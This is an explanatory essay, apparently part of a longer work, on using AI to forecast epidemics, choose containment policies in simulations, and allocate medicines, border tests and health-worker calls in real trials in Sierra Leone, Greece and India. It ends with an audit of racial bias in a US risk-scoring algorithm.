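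People also react to forecasts. Suppose 1,000 people will need hospital care if nobody changes their plans, and a published forecast frightens people into preventing one admission for every two it predicts. A forecast of 1,000 would lead to 500 admissions and look badly wrong, despite doing a lot of good. A forecast of 667 would come true. An AI could find that number if it knew how people would react, but their reaction depends on how much they trust the AI, which may change after every forecast. COVID-19 cases were harder to forecast than deaths, perhaps partly because next month's cases depend on what people do in the meantime, while deaths follow infections that have already happened. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* marks the date when officials paused public communication of the case forecasts.

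An AI's forecasts would be harder to judge if it also gave orders. If it predicted a disaster, closed the schools and no disaster followed, the low number of cases could mean either that the closure worked or that the forecast was wrong. Simulations can compare outcomes with and without the closure, but only inside a model.

Chance matters most at the very beginning. Imagine a virus that four out of five infected people pass to nobody, while the fifth passes it to ten others. The average is two new infections per person, so an established epidemic doubles with each round of infection. If q is the probability that an outbreak starting from one person dies out, then:

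q = 0.8 + 0.2 × q¹⁰

The first term covers a person who infects nobody, and the second covers one who infects ten people whose own chains of infection all die out. The solution is about 0.83, so an AI that knew everything about the virus, but not who would meet whom, could say only that one infected traveller had a 17% chance of starting an epidemic. After ten infected travellers had arrived separately, the chance would be 84%. The forecast would then be more certain, but health workers would have ten chains of infection to trace.

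## Simulations of AI-chosen containment policy

A minister with a good forecast still has to decide whether to close schools. Some researchers have given that decision to software. They train the software to contain outbreaks in simulated populations, because nobody can run the same epidemic twice under different rules.

### How an epidemic grows in a model

Most of these simulations build on the SIR model, which dates from 1927. It divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) or recovered (R). Each day:

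new infections = β × I × S/N

recoveries = I/D

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the number of days an infection lasts.

Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million are infected, each infects about 0.36 others a day (β = 0.36), and an infection lasts 10 days on average (D = 10). About 360 people catch the virus that day and 100 recover, so 1,260 are infected the next day. If infections keep growing by 26% a day, they double every three days.

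Multiplying β by D gives the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. It is 3.6 in this city. *Epidemic Informatics and Control*, written by Yang, Zhang and colleagues during the first wave of COVID-19 in 2020, cites estimates for the virus from 1.4 to 6.49, with a mean of 3.28. An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. In the example, that happens once 72% of people are no longer susceptible, or once restrictions cut contacts by more than 72%.

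If the city acts twelve days earlier, it avoids four doublings, so it has about one sixteenth as many infections on the day it would otherwise have acted. The restrictions can also be shorter. If they cut contacts by 80%, infections halve about every 24 days, so starting with a sixteenth of the infections saves four halvings, or more than three months of restrictions, to reach any given level. But nearly everyone is still susceptible at the end, so the virus will spread again if the city returns to normal. Acting early gives the city more time to get a vaccine or improve testing.

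### How software learns to close and reopen a town

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. It suits epidemics because a closure costs money today and prevents infections weeks later, so the best choice on one day depends on what follows. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a simulated town of 1,000 people, with homes, schools, shops, hair salons and a hospital that could treat ten critically ill patients. People moved around hour by hour and infected some of those they met.

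The state is the situation in the town on a given day. The software saw only part of it, through test results and hospital numbers, which lagged behind the true infections and understated them. Its action each day was to raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions, from stage 0 (none) to stage 4 (the strictest). The reward was:

reward = −0.4 × (patients above capacity ÷ capacity) − 0.1 × (stage ÷ 4)^1.5

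There was also a small penalty for changing the stage. Without it, some typical days would score as follows:

| Critically ill patients | Stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.035 |
| 8 | 4 | −0.1 |
| 15 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 15 | 4 | −0.3 |

The formula does not include deaths. A policy that kept eight people critically ill would score the same as one that kept two, if the restrictions were the same.

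The program that set the restrictions made poor choices at first. A second program, called the critic, learned to estimate how much reward would eventually follow each choice, and the first program shifted towards choices with higher estimates. The simulation restarted after every 120 simulated days. Training took about a million steps, which is more than 8,000 epidemics if each step was one day. The critic had access to the true number of infections, but the program that set the restrictions did not, so the finished policy did not need information that a real government would lack.

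The best hand-written policy imposed the strictest stage for 30 days once ten people were infected, then relaxed the rules one stage at a time, with ten days at each intermediate stage. The learned policy beat it on every measure that Kompella and colleagues compared. It also worked in a town of 10,000 without retraining. When it could change the rules daily, it briefly alternated between stages 3 and 4 around day 40, which would frustrate shop owners. It still worked well when it could change the rules only every three days, and a weekly limit lowered the reward slightly.

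The researchers studied testing separately rather than letting the software control it. Testing everyone daily and quarantining those who tested positive worked best, although people with false negative results sometimes kept the virus spreading slowly. An AI could also control testing if its designers added the number of tests to its actions and the cost of those tests to its reward.

### Evolved policies and the XPRIZE contest

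*From Prediction to Prescription* (Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues, 2020) produced a range of policies from which a politician could choose, whereas a single reward formula fixes the trade-off between health and restrictions before training starts. It used a search modelled on evolution instead of reinforcement learning. One neural network learned from 20 countries' records to predict cases under eight kinds of restriction. Then 250 other networks proposed restrictions, and the first network predicted the results over 180 days. The search kept the best proposers, combined and altered them, and repeated this for 110 generations. The resulting policies ranged from closing almost everything to lifting every restriction.

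The policies in the middle of the range tended to keep restrictions on schools and workplaces longest, and some alternated weekly between opening workplaces and partly closing them. But the search measured each policy's burden by adding up official strictness levels, so closing every school counted the same as banning arrivals from some foreign regions. If the measure had counted lost education, the search might have found policies that reopened schools sooner.

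Miikkulainen and colleagues also simulated policies starting in March 2020. For the UK, one policy would have closed schools on 16 March, eight days before the lockdown, and the model predicted far fewer cases even without a full lockdown. This is plausible because acting early prevents later infections, but nobody can test it because the policy was never used. In Italy, the lockdown was followed by many more cases than the model predicted. The researchers suggest that Italians may not have followed the rules closely at that stage, or that an older population was more susceptible.

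The approach then became an international contest, the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge of 2020–21. According to *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024), 102 teams from 23 countries submitted 169 programs that proposed restrictions for 235 countries and regions. A region could not try several teams' plans at once, so the organisers scored the plans with a predictive model.

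Meyerson and colleagues later converted all 169 programs into neural networks and evolved them further. The new policies improved on about three quarters of the best trade-offs among the converted entries. However, the same predictive model guided the search and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from exploiting that model's errors. *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (2023) reports that some of the contest's results informed decision-makers, but this is not evidence that the advice saved lives.

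### How the weights change the policy

Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) studied the trade-off between deaths and income more directly in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*. Their AI Economist, developed at the software company Salesforce, simulated the United States from March 2020 to April 2021. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy for each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., that chose how strict its rules would be. Another policy, for the federal government, chose daily payments of up to $55 per person. Payments softened the economic loss from closing businesses, so the federal government could encourage stricter rules without ordering them.

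Each government maximised:

welfare = α × health index + (1 − α) × economic index

The health index fell as deaths rose, and the economic index rose with output. For each government, the researchers set α, the weight between the two indices, at the value that made its actual policies score best. With those weights, the AI's policies were stricter at first than the actual ones and relaxed sooner. In simulation, they led to considerably fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Welfare was 4.7% higher at the federal level and also rose for 33 of the 51 state-level governments.

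The researchers then quadrupled the federal government's weight on health relative to the economy. If α had started at 0.5, for example, this would have raised it to 0.8.

| Policy | Federal payments |
|---|---|
| Actual policy | $630 billion |
| AI with the original weights | $35 billion |
| AI with four times the relative federal weight on health | $4.4 trillion |

The AI spent about 125 times as much in the last row as in the row above. The virus and the economy worked the same way in both rows, so a better forecast could not determine which amount Congress should spend.

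Neither index counts liberty for its own sake, so a rule against visiting a dying parent would matter only through its effects on deaths and output. Designers could add a term for liberty, but they would then have to decide how many deaths a month of such rules must prevent to be justified. This is a harder version of the problem of choosing a weight for the worse off.

### Newer controllers and simulated citizens

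*Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu and Liu, March 2026) surveys research on reinforcement learning in disease control. It covers distributing supplies, balancing lives against livelihoods, combining several measures and coordinating regions.

Some newer systems update their estimates of how an epidemic is spreading as it unfolds. Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, simulated 300 days of the epidemic in England from August 2020. Every ten days, their system used the latest number of intensive-care patients to revise its estimates of how fast the virus spread under four levels of restriction. It then simulated the next 100 days and chose a level. One version used reinforcement learning to build a table of choices, and another followed three thresholds that officials could easily read.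 Both put much less strain on intensive care than the government's real policy had. But the researchers simulated the epidemic with the same kind of model that the system used for planning, so they did not test it on an epidemic that spread differently from its model.

Designers also have to invent much of a reward function like the one Iannucci and colleagues use. They call their costs illustrative and expect policymakers to substitute their own. Before weighting, full lockdown costs 800 units on the first day and 24,000 on the thirtieth, while mild closures cost about 170 on the thirtieth day. Above 6,000 intensive-care patients, the daily penalty is 100,000 regardless of how many more there are.

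A language model can also make the decisions without any training on epidemics. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) told GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to act as the mayor of a city of a million people and set business restrictions each week for a year. They instructed it to keep the city open unless case numbers clearly justified restrictions. With this prompt alone, the model mostly reacted after cases had risen. Adding a paragraph to the prompt that explained how infections, immunity and restrictions affect one another cut total cases by about a third.

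Averaging the decisions of ten copies did not reliably help. When the simulated public took no precautions, ten copies without the explanation led to about a third more cases than one copy did, while ten copies with it cut cases by about half. Combining forecasts usually improves them, but here a single copy's decision to lift every restriction could weaken the whole city's response. A much stronger model might not need the explanation, so the result is better evidence of how such systems fail than of how well current ones would perform.

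In a second version of the city, people became more careful as cases rose. At 2,000 cases a day, their caution halved transmission, which was enough to stop this virus from spreading further even without restrictions. All versions of the mayor then had far fewer cases and the differences between them shrank, so public behavior can matter as much as who governs.

Other researchers use language models to simulate the public. *From Risk Perception to Behavior* (2026) argues that these models could predict how people respond to a new disease or policy when there is little data for a conventional model. Asking a language model about millions of people one by one would cost too much, so *Large Population Models* (2025) groups people into types by characteristics such as age, income and occupation. If the language model gives retired people on low incomes a 70% chance of staying at home, the simulation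 can keep a random 70% of them there. It can also make people comply less the longer restrictions last.

*The Epi-LLM Framework* (2026) compares simulated people's behaviour with that of real people, which is the right test. Replaying COVID-19 would be a weak version of this test, because language models are trained on many accounts of what people did in 2020. They could reproduce that behaviour from their training data and still be wrong about how people would behave in the next pandemic.

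### From the simulator to a country

A simulation cannot show that people will comply with restrictions. Suppose an AI orders restrictions that would cut contacts by 80% in the city with a reproduction number of 3.6. If everyone complies, the number falls to 0.72 and the epidemic shrinks, but if contacts fall by only 60%, the number is 1.44 and infections double about every 16 days. Kompella and colleagues gave each simulated person a set probability of breaking the rules. Trott and colleagues assumed that the same restrictions always have the same effect, though they acknowledge that people may tire of them.

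A superintelligence might predict compliance much better, and might notice that people stay at home more readily when they receive sick pay. But people would still choose whether to comply, and their choice may depend on who gives the orders. All records of behavior in lockdowns come from places with human governments, so they may be a poor guide to how people would respond to orders from an AI. An AI could compel people to obey, but that would require the emergency powers that make concentrated control dangerous.

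It is also hard to show that a simulated world resembles the real one. Kompella and colleagues calibrated their simulated town mainly to match the roughly 30 days that deaths took to peak in Sweden, but many different towns could match that number. The AI Economist's simulation explained 35% of the variation in deaths in the 2021 data. It left out infections spreading between states and treated everyone as equally affected by the virus and by unemployment. The AI's advantage held under most changes to the simulation's estimates of how restrictions affect infections and jobs, which is reassuring about errors in those estimates but does not test the effect of travel between states.

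A superintelligence could probably build much better simulations and spot mechanisms that current ones leave out. Past records would still limit it. Governments often closed schools and shops at about the same time, just as people were becoming frightened, so it is hard to separate the effects of each closure from the effects of fear. Reopening schools first in randomly chosen regions would provide better evidence, but parents and parliaments would have to agree to the experiment.

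Finally, a policy that works against one pathogen may fail against another. In the AI Economist's simulation, COVID-19 had one variant, nobody was reinfected and vaccines gave complete protection. The model Iannucci and colleagues used had one transmission rate for each level of restriction, although the more contagious Alpha variant spread through England during the period they replayed. Diseases can differ even more than variants do. People with SARS in 2003 mostly infected others after becoming visibly ill, so isolating patients worked well. A policy trained only on COVID-19, which often spreads before symptoms appear, might close a country's schools when isolation would have been enough.

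Greater intelligence could help most with this last problem. Designers can already train a policy on many invented diseases instead of one. A superintelligence might work out how a new virus spreads from the first few dozen patients and tailor its plan to that virus. It would still need those patients' records, and a government that feared a travel ban might withhold them.

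## Field trials of AI allocation in national programmes

Three programmes have used AI to allocate scarce health resources, and their designers measured the results. Sierra Leone used it for medicines, Greece for COVID-19 tests at its borders, and an Indian charity for phone calls from health workers. These tasks are far narrower than running a health system, but the evidence is better than a simulation's because real clinics, travellers and mothers could behave in ways nobody had programmed.

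### Medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone has one of the world's highest rates of maternal death, at 717 for every 100,000 live births. Since 2010 it has offered free care and medicines to pregnant women and children under five. Most of the medicines are donated, so the supply varies a lot, and the National Medical Supplies Agency delivers them only once every three months. Clinics may have none for weeks if they receive too little, or let them expire if they receive too much. In Tonkolili district in early 2022, 22% of the clinics with stock had more than they needed, and 10% of those that had run out before were still short.

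The agency used to divide the supply with a spreadsheet. District managers often changed the figures by hand because they didn't think the spreadsheet reflected what clinics needed. In 2023 the agency started using a machine-learning system. *Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning* (Chung, Abdulai and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the system, and the preprint *Improving Access to Essential Medicines in Sierra Leone via Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues) explains how it works.

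The system first forecasts how much of each product each clinic's patients will need. Each combination of product and clinic had only 28 reliable records on average, too few to train a separate model, so the researchers trained one model for each group of related products, using every clinic's records. If demand for malaria tablets rises in certain months at well-documented clinics, the model can apply that pattern to a clinic with hardly any records.

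Those records can understate demand. If a clinic runs out after handing out 40 courses of a drug, its records show 40 however many patients came. The researchers excluded periods when a drug had run out from the training data, but that removes the most data from the clinics that run out most often. Poor clinics also have fewer staff to fill in the forms. To correct for this, the researchers used census figures, satellite images and travel times to estimate how many people each clinic serves. Where records are thin, the system adjusts its forecast towards what a population of that size would normally need.

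Training also gave more weight to the forecasts most likely to affect patients, a method the researchers call decision-aware learning. An error of 20 courses does no harm at a clinic with plenty to spare, but it could leave 20 people without treatment at a clinic that is about to run out.

The last step is to divide each product among the clinics so that they turn away as few patients as possible. Minimising the number of clinics that run out can leave more patients without treatment. For example, 300 courses of a drug might have to be shared between a hospital with 300 patients who need it and ten small clinics that usually need 10 courses each but occasionally need 30. Giving every clinic 30 courses ensures that only the hospital runs out, but in a typical quarter 200 courses would sit unused while the hospital turned away 300 people. Giving each clinic 10 courses and the hospital 200 would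 reduce that number to 100.

In the second quarter of 2023, the government tried the system in 5 randomly chosen districts out of the country's 16. It had already fixed the amounts of medicine for the other 11 districts, so the system could not improve its results by diverting medicine from them. The analysis covered 1,058 health facilities, 312 of them in the five districts.

With so few districts, a simple comparison could easily mislead, since an outbreak or a strike in one district would affect all its clinics at once. Chung and colleagues therefore used synthetic difference-in-differences, which compares facilities in the five districts with a weighted average of facilities elsewhere that had followed the same trend before the trial. They attributed any gap that opened afterwards to the new system. They estimated that the system raised consumption of the medicines by 19%, with no increase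 in supply.

Facilities that had often run out of stock before gained more. Penn Today's *Transforming health care logistics with low cost AI* reports a 32% increase for them, lower than the preprint's 44%. Their larger gain matters because a system trained on incomplete records could easily have favoured the clinics with the best records.

The preprint estimates a rise of 36% in the three districts that followed the recommendations most closely. This is consistent with the system's advice being better than the managers' changes to it. But the districts were not randomly assigned to follow the advice closely, and those that did may also have been better at delivering medicines.

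The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The preprint measures consumption on a standardised scale, where zero means average use of a product rather than no use. If the average clinic uses 100 packs and the standard deviation is 50, a clinic that uses 125 packs scores 0.5. Raising that score by 19% takes only about five more packs, an increase of 4%. The increase in medicine handed out was therefore probably smaller than 19%. A separate comparison, with 25 products that the government was still allocating in other ways, gave an estimate of 48% on the same kind of scale.

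The government extended the system nationwide the next quarter. According to Penn Today, it now helps allocate more than 70 products, covers an estimated two million women and children, and costs $30 a month in server fees. Officials can override any recommendation. The researchers did not measure whether fewer mothers died. A fall in deaths would be much harder to detect in one quarter than a change in the use of medicines.

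### Border tests in Greece

In the summer of 2020 Greece wanted tourists to return, but it could test only about one in six arriving households for COVID-19. From August to the end of October, a system called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how it worked. Like the systems that learned to close simulated towns, Eva used reinforcement learning, but it learned from real test results as they came in.

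Travellers filled in a form at least a day before they arrived, giving their age, gender, and the country and region they were coming from. Eva grouped them into types, which in practice depended only on country and region, and estimated each day what share of each type had the virus. This was difficult because only about 2 in 1,000 travellers were infected. If one of the first ten people tested from a small country is positive, the raw rate is 10%, but ten tests are too few to make that a reliable estimate. Eva used a statistical method that pulls such estimates towards the usual rate. The effect is like adding 500 earlier travellers, one of them infected, to the ten real ones, which lowers the estimate to 2 in 510, or about 0.4%.

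Eva then allocated the day's tests. Testing the types with the highest estimated rates would catch the most cases that day, which researchers call exploitation. But if Eva did only that, it would soon have no recent results for the other types and could miss a sudden outbreak. It therefore used some tests for exploration, to learn about types whose rates were uncertain. If 1% of travellers from a region were infected, for example, there would still be an 82% chance that the first 20 tested would all be negative. A system that relied on the resulting estimate of zero would never test anyone from that region again, so it could not correct the error.

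To balance the two aims, Eva gave each traveller type a score that rose with its estimated infection rate and with the uncertainty about that rate. Laboratories took up to two days to return results, so the score also accounted for the information expected from pending tests. The designers had to explain to officials why scarce tests should go to travellers who did not look especially risky. They had chosen methods that made this easy to explain, and could show the range of plausible rates for each type.

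The table compares the number of asymptomatic infected travellers Eva found with estimates of how many other methods would have found using the same number of tests.

| Alternative method | Eva's advantage, August–September | Eva's advantage, October |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at random | 1.85 times | 1.36 times |
| Using each country's reported cases per person | 1.45 times | 1.09 times |
| Using each country's deaths per person | 1.37 times | 1.13 times |
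| Using each country's share of positive tests | 1.25 times | 1.14 times |

Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) gives the same peak-season figures for the version that *Nature* published. Eva's advantage shrank in October because fewer people were travelling, so Greece could test about 31% of arrivals instead of 18%. If Greece could have tested everyone, choosing whom to test would have made no difference. Better allocation therefore helps most when a resource is very scarce, and buying more of the resource can substitute for allocating it better.

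Even at its best, Eva missed most infected travellers. Randomly testing 18% of arrivals should find about 18% of the infected ones, and Eva found 1.85 times as many, or roughly a third.

Greece did not run the other methods alongside Eva, so the researchers reweighted Eva's results to estimate how many infections those methods would have found. If Eva tested 60% of travellers of one type and random testing would have covered 20%, each infection Eva found in that group counts as a third of an infection for random testing. If Eva tested only 10% of another type, each infection there counts as two. This works well if the testing rates are accurate and Eva tested at least some people of every type. The estimate is more convincing than one from a simulated epidemic because it uses real infections and requires no assumptions about how the virus spreads.

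Public statistics were a poor guide to which travellers were infected. Bastani and colleagues trained models on each country's cases, deaths and testing to tell high-risk countries from low-risk ones. Given one of each, the models picked the riskier country 50–52% of the time, barely better than chance. Accuracy rose to 62% when a model also included the country's identity. The researchers treated Eva's estimates as correct, so errors in those estimates would make the public figures look worse than they were. Reported cases also tended to lag about nine days behind infections among travellers. Eva collected new data, but a more intelligent analyst with only the public data might not have done much better than these models.

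Officials set the number of tests at each port, and within those limits Eva chose whom to test without human approval. Eva also suggested countries for Greece's "grey list", but the COVID-19 task force and the prime minister's office made the decisions, and they listed ten countries over the summer. Everyone coming from a listed country needed a negative test before travelling, which reduced non-essential travel from that country by about 39%. The researchers estimate that the early listings kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% of the number Eva caught.

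In theory, the designers could have automated these decisions too, by asking officials how many infections they would accept to keep a given number of tourists. But it was difficult to get an answer, because officials preferred to stay flexible and take other factors into account. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* describes the listings as diplomatically sensitive.

Greece went back into lockdown when the tourist season ended, but the virus was also spreading inside the country, so the lockdown does not show that Eva failed. The study counts infections found at the border, so we cannot tell from it how many illnesses or deaths Eva prevented.

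### Phone calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, most of them poor. The messages last a minute or two and match the stage of pregnancy or the age of the baby. About 22% of women drop out within three months. A call from a health worker can persuade a woman to start listening again, but there are far more women than health workers can phone.

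ARMMAN and researchers at Google built a system called SAHELI to choose which women to call each week. It treats the choice as a restless bandit problem. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. In the problem, a gambler with a limited number of coins has to decide which machines to play. The machines are "restless" if they change even when nobody plays them, just as a woman may start or stop listening without a call.

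SAHELI classes a woman as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise. It estimates from past records how likely she is to change state with and without a call. The best choice of whom to call depends on how long each woman would keep listening, as well as on how likely the call is to bring her back. Suppose two women have stopped listening and would not start again on their own. A call has a 25% chance of bringing back the first, who would then listen for ten weeks on average, and a 40% chance of bringing back the second, who would listen for two. Calling the first woman therefore adds an average of 2.5 weeks of listening, compared with 0.8 for the second.

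Working out the best plan for thousands of women at once would take far too much computation, so SAHELI uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle published in 1988. If the charity received a reward each time it did not call a woman, her Whittle index would be the smallest reward that made calling and not calling her equally good. The more a call would achieve, the higher the index. The system calculates each woman's index separately, and health workers call the women with the highest indices.

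*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the method on 23,003 women, divided at random into three equal groups. In one group, health workers called the women SAHELI selected. In another, they called the same number of women in order of enrolment. The third group received no extra calls. All the women still received the automated messages, and the health workers did not know which group a woman was in.

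For each of seven weeks, the researchers measured how far the number of listeners had fallen from its starting level, then added up the weekly figures. The total for the group without extra calls was 1,944. Calling women in order of enrolment reduced it by 101, or 5%, and calling the women SAHELI chose reduced it by 622, or 32%. Health workers made about 225 calls a week in each of the two groups that received calls, so ten calls gained about four weeks of listening with SAHELI and less than one week when women were called in order of enrolment.

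The comparison with no calls measures the combined benefit of calling and of choosing well whom to call. Only the comparison with calls made in order of enrolment isolates the benefit of SAHELI's choices, and there the evidence was weaker. If SAHELI's choices were no better than enrolment order, a difference at least as large as the one observed would still occur about 10% of the time (p = 0.098), which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

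Even a trial with 23,003 participants can leave the effect of an allocation rule in doubt, for reasons explained in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023). In a drug trial, each patient's result is separate evidence about the drug. A rule for allocating calls chooses for a whole group at once, so each group provides only one independent test of the rule. Most women also get no call under any rule, and random changes in their listening make the rule's effect harder to detect. The paper's partial solution is to find participants who could have swapped groups without changing who received a call, and to average over all those possible swaps. This reduced the error by up to about 70%.

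A later trial supports the method but shows that results can vary widely. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe a six-week test on 9,000 women. A version of SAHELI that first predicted women's behaviour and then chose whom to call reduced the loss of listeners by 10%. A similar approach had reduced it by 32% in the first trial, even though health workers called a smaller share of the women each week. A newer version reduced it by 31% in the new trial. Its designers had trained its predictions to produce good choices of whom to call, much as in Sierra Leone, rather than to be as accurate as possible overall.

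ARMMAN began using SAHELI in April 2022, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) pointed out that the programme had always measured success by how much mothers listened to its messages, which is only a proxy for health. In *Beyond Listenership* (2025), Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues looked for changes in what mothers knew and did. They randomly divided 34,453 women into a group that could receive calls and one that could not, and later interviewed some of them by phone. The interviewers did not know who had received a call.

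After giving birth, 31% of the women who had received a call were still taking calcium, compared with 24% of the comparison group (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28% and 23% (p = 0.098). Women who had received a call were also more likely to know their baby's birth weight (p = 0.008). These results are encouraging, but the survey had 23 questions, so about one would reach significance at the 5% level by chance even if the calls had changed nothing.

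How the researchers chose women to interview could also have exaggerated the benefit. In the group that received calls, they surveyed only women who had answered the health worker's call, while the comparison group could include women who would not have picked up. Women who answer calls may also be better at remembering to take their tablets. The researchers matched women in the two groups with similar Whittle indices, but the index may not fully capture this difference.

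This trial also had no group in which health workers called women chosen by another method. It therefore provides some evidence that the calls improved health behaviour, but no evidence that using the AI to choose whom to call improved it.

In the later SAHELI study, a woman could receive only one call, and only if she had answered at least one message in the previous four weeks. The answering requirement saves health workers from dialling dead numbers, but it excludes women who have stopped answering, some of whom may need help most. The index can also pass over women in greater need, because it favours those whose behaviour a call is likely to change. A prioritarian might give some of the calls to worse-off women even if fewer of them would respond.

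Related methods have since spread to Kilkari, a messaging service that India's health ministry launched, where the AI chooses when to call. Kilkari has over 3 million subscribers, according to *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program*. In a trial with about 6,500 participants, Dasgupta et al. (2025), in *Learning to Call*, found that the AI increased the share of calls that women answered. Google's *Making every call count* reports increases of up to 12% at certain times of day in a pilot with about 17,500 participants.

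### How the three designs compare

| | Sierra Leone | Greece | India (first trial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers or officials randomised | Which districts started first | Nothing that separated Eva from the alternatives | Which group each woman joined |
| Alternative | Older methods in other districts | Estimated results of other testing rules | Calls in order of enrolment, or no extra calls |
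| Outcome | Medicine that patients received | Infected travellers found | Weeks of listening |
| Who had the final say | Officials, on every allocation | Eva on whom to test, officials on test numbers and travel rules | SAHELI on the weekly list, ARMMAN on the number of calls and who was eligible |

India's first trial has the cleanest design, because it assigned women to groups at random. Sierra Leone's trial was also randomised, but with only 16 districts it needed a statistical model to make the comparison fair. Eva's evaluation relies most on calculation, though it starts from real test results.

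Under the delegation terms used earlier, Sierra Leone's system gives advice, while Eva made bounded decisions. SAHELI comes close to making bounded decisions too, since software sent its weekly list straight to health workers. The size of the benefit does not seem to depend on how much authority the system had. Sierra Leone's managers could refuse any recommendation, but deliveries in the five districts were an 89% to 100% match with the system's figures.

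In all three cases, the people who built the system also helped to evaluate it. Successful projects are more likely than failures to be published in *Nature*, so these three probably make AI allocation look better than it generally is. Auditors have found systems already in use that harmed the patients they were meant to help.

### From one goal to a whole health service

People set the goal in each programme before using the software. Sierra Leone's system allocates each product separately, so it doesn't weigh malaria tablets for children against a drug that stops bleeding after childbirth. Eva compared only infections with one another, and SAHELI compared only weeks of listening. None of the systems set its programme's budget.

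An AI in charge of a whole health service would have to make those comparisons, because it could spend the same money on finding more infected travellers, phoning more mothers or buying more medicine. To convert all three benefits into QALYs, it would need to know how much health each one produces, which these trials did not measure. It would also have to decide how much weight to give the worse off, and a trial can't determine that weight.

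Greece's experience suggests that officials would find it hard to supply the missing weights. They could not easily put a number on the trade-off between infections and tourism. Laboratories needed different types of swab, and officials wanted each port to use a single type "as much as possible", but nobody could easily say how many missed infections that convenience was worth. A superintelligence might infer what officials valued from their past decisions, but it would still have to guess about situations they had never faced, and officials might reject its guesses. Some researchers are trying to let staff state their goals in plain language, which a language model then turns into a reward. This makes goals easier to enter but does not resolve disagreements about them.

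Local knowledge sometimes helps to choose a goal. In Sierra Leone, the researchers were unsure whether to give priority to rural clinics or to keep larger facilities from running out of medicine. *Behind the Paper*, a first-hand account of the project, describes how visits changed their view. Small clinics were often unreliable or closed, so in an emergency patients travelled to larger ones, and medicine sent to the nearest clinic would not have helped them. An AI could learn this from good enough records, but a clinic that closes without telling anyone may not be recorded as closed.

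These goals were also unusually easy to agree on because hardly anyone lost much. If a clinic has medicine that will expire before anyone needs it, sending some elsewhere doesn't harm its patients. But a health service also has to make decisions that leave some people worse off, such as closing a maternity ward to pay for a cancer unit. The women who would have used the ward can protest, sue or vote against the government. Managers' acceptance of a list of medicine deliveries is therefore weak evidence that the public would accept an AI's list of closures.

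These trials also gave quick feedback. Eva received test results within two days, SAHELI received weekly data on who was listening, and Sierra Leone could correct a bad forecast the next quarter. If an AI moved money from hospitals to childhood nutrition, some of the benefits would take decades to appear, and by then so much else would have changed that it would be hard to tell whether the decision had been right.

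A trial of a whole-system manager would also face a more extreme form of the statistical problem that Mate, Wilder and colleagues describe. A country has only one health service, so handing it to an AI would be a single test with no comparison group. Randomising districts would help, but the districts could affect one another. If an AI attracted nurses from neighbouring districts, its own hospitals would improve and the others would get worse, so the comparison would overstate the AI's benefit. Sierra Leone avoided this by fixing the other districts' medicine supplies in advance. Fixing the supply of nurses, patients and money all at once would be much harder.

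A government could instead expand an AI's role gradually, letting it move medicines between districts, then equipment, then part of a budget, and testing each step before taking the next. This would be a sensible way to learn how far the AI's limited authority can extend, but it would provide much less evidence about full authority, because officials could stop the system at every step. In Sierra Leone, managers at the agency and in the districts reviewed the allocations before shipment, so the trial measured how well the software worked with human review.

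## Audits of algorithms that already ration care

The trials in Sierra Leone, Greece and India measured how well software achieved a goal its designers had chosen. Auditors look for people who lost out, including people the designers never thought about. Software already influences which Americans get extra nursing support, which British patients get a donor liver, and which treatments US insurers pay for. None of these systems is close to superintelligent, and one of those described here was a points formula that a manager could have calculated by hand, but their faults are still relevant because several had little to do with weak predictions.

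### Cost as a proxy for illness

Many US hospitals offer extra help to patients with complicated illnesses. Nurses phone them, arrange appointments and check their medicines. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to rank patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program, which gave each patient a risk score without using race as an input.

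The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores, and asked doctors to consider others who scored roughly in the top half. The researchers had the patients' scores, medical records and bills, so they could compare black and white patients with equal scores. They found that black patients had to be sicker to qualify automatically. At the cut-off, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

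The designers had trained the software to predict the next year's medical costs. Its predictions were about equally accurate for black and white patients, but black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients because they received less care. Suppose two people have the same heart disease. One sees a specialist every month, while the other rarely sees a doctor because she can't get time off work. The second patient costs less and so gets a lower score, although a nurse's phone call might help her more.

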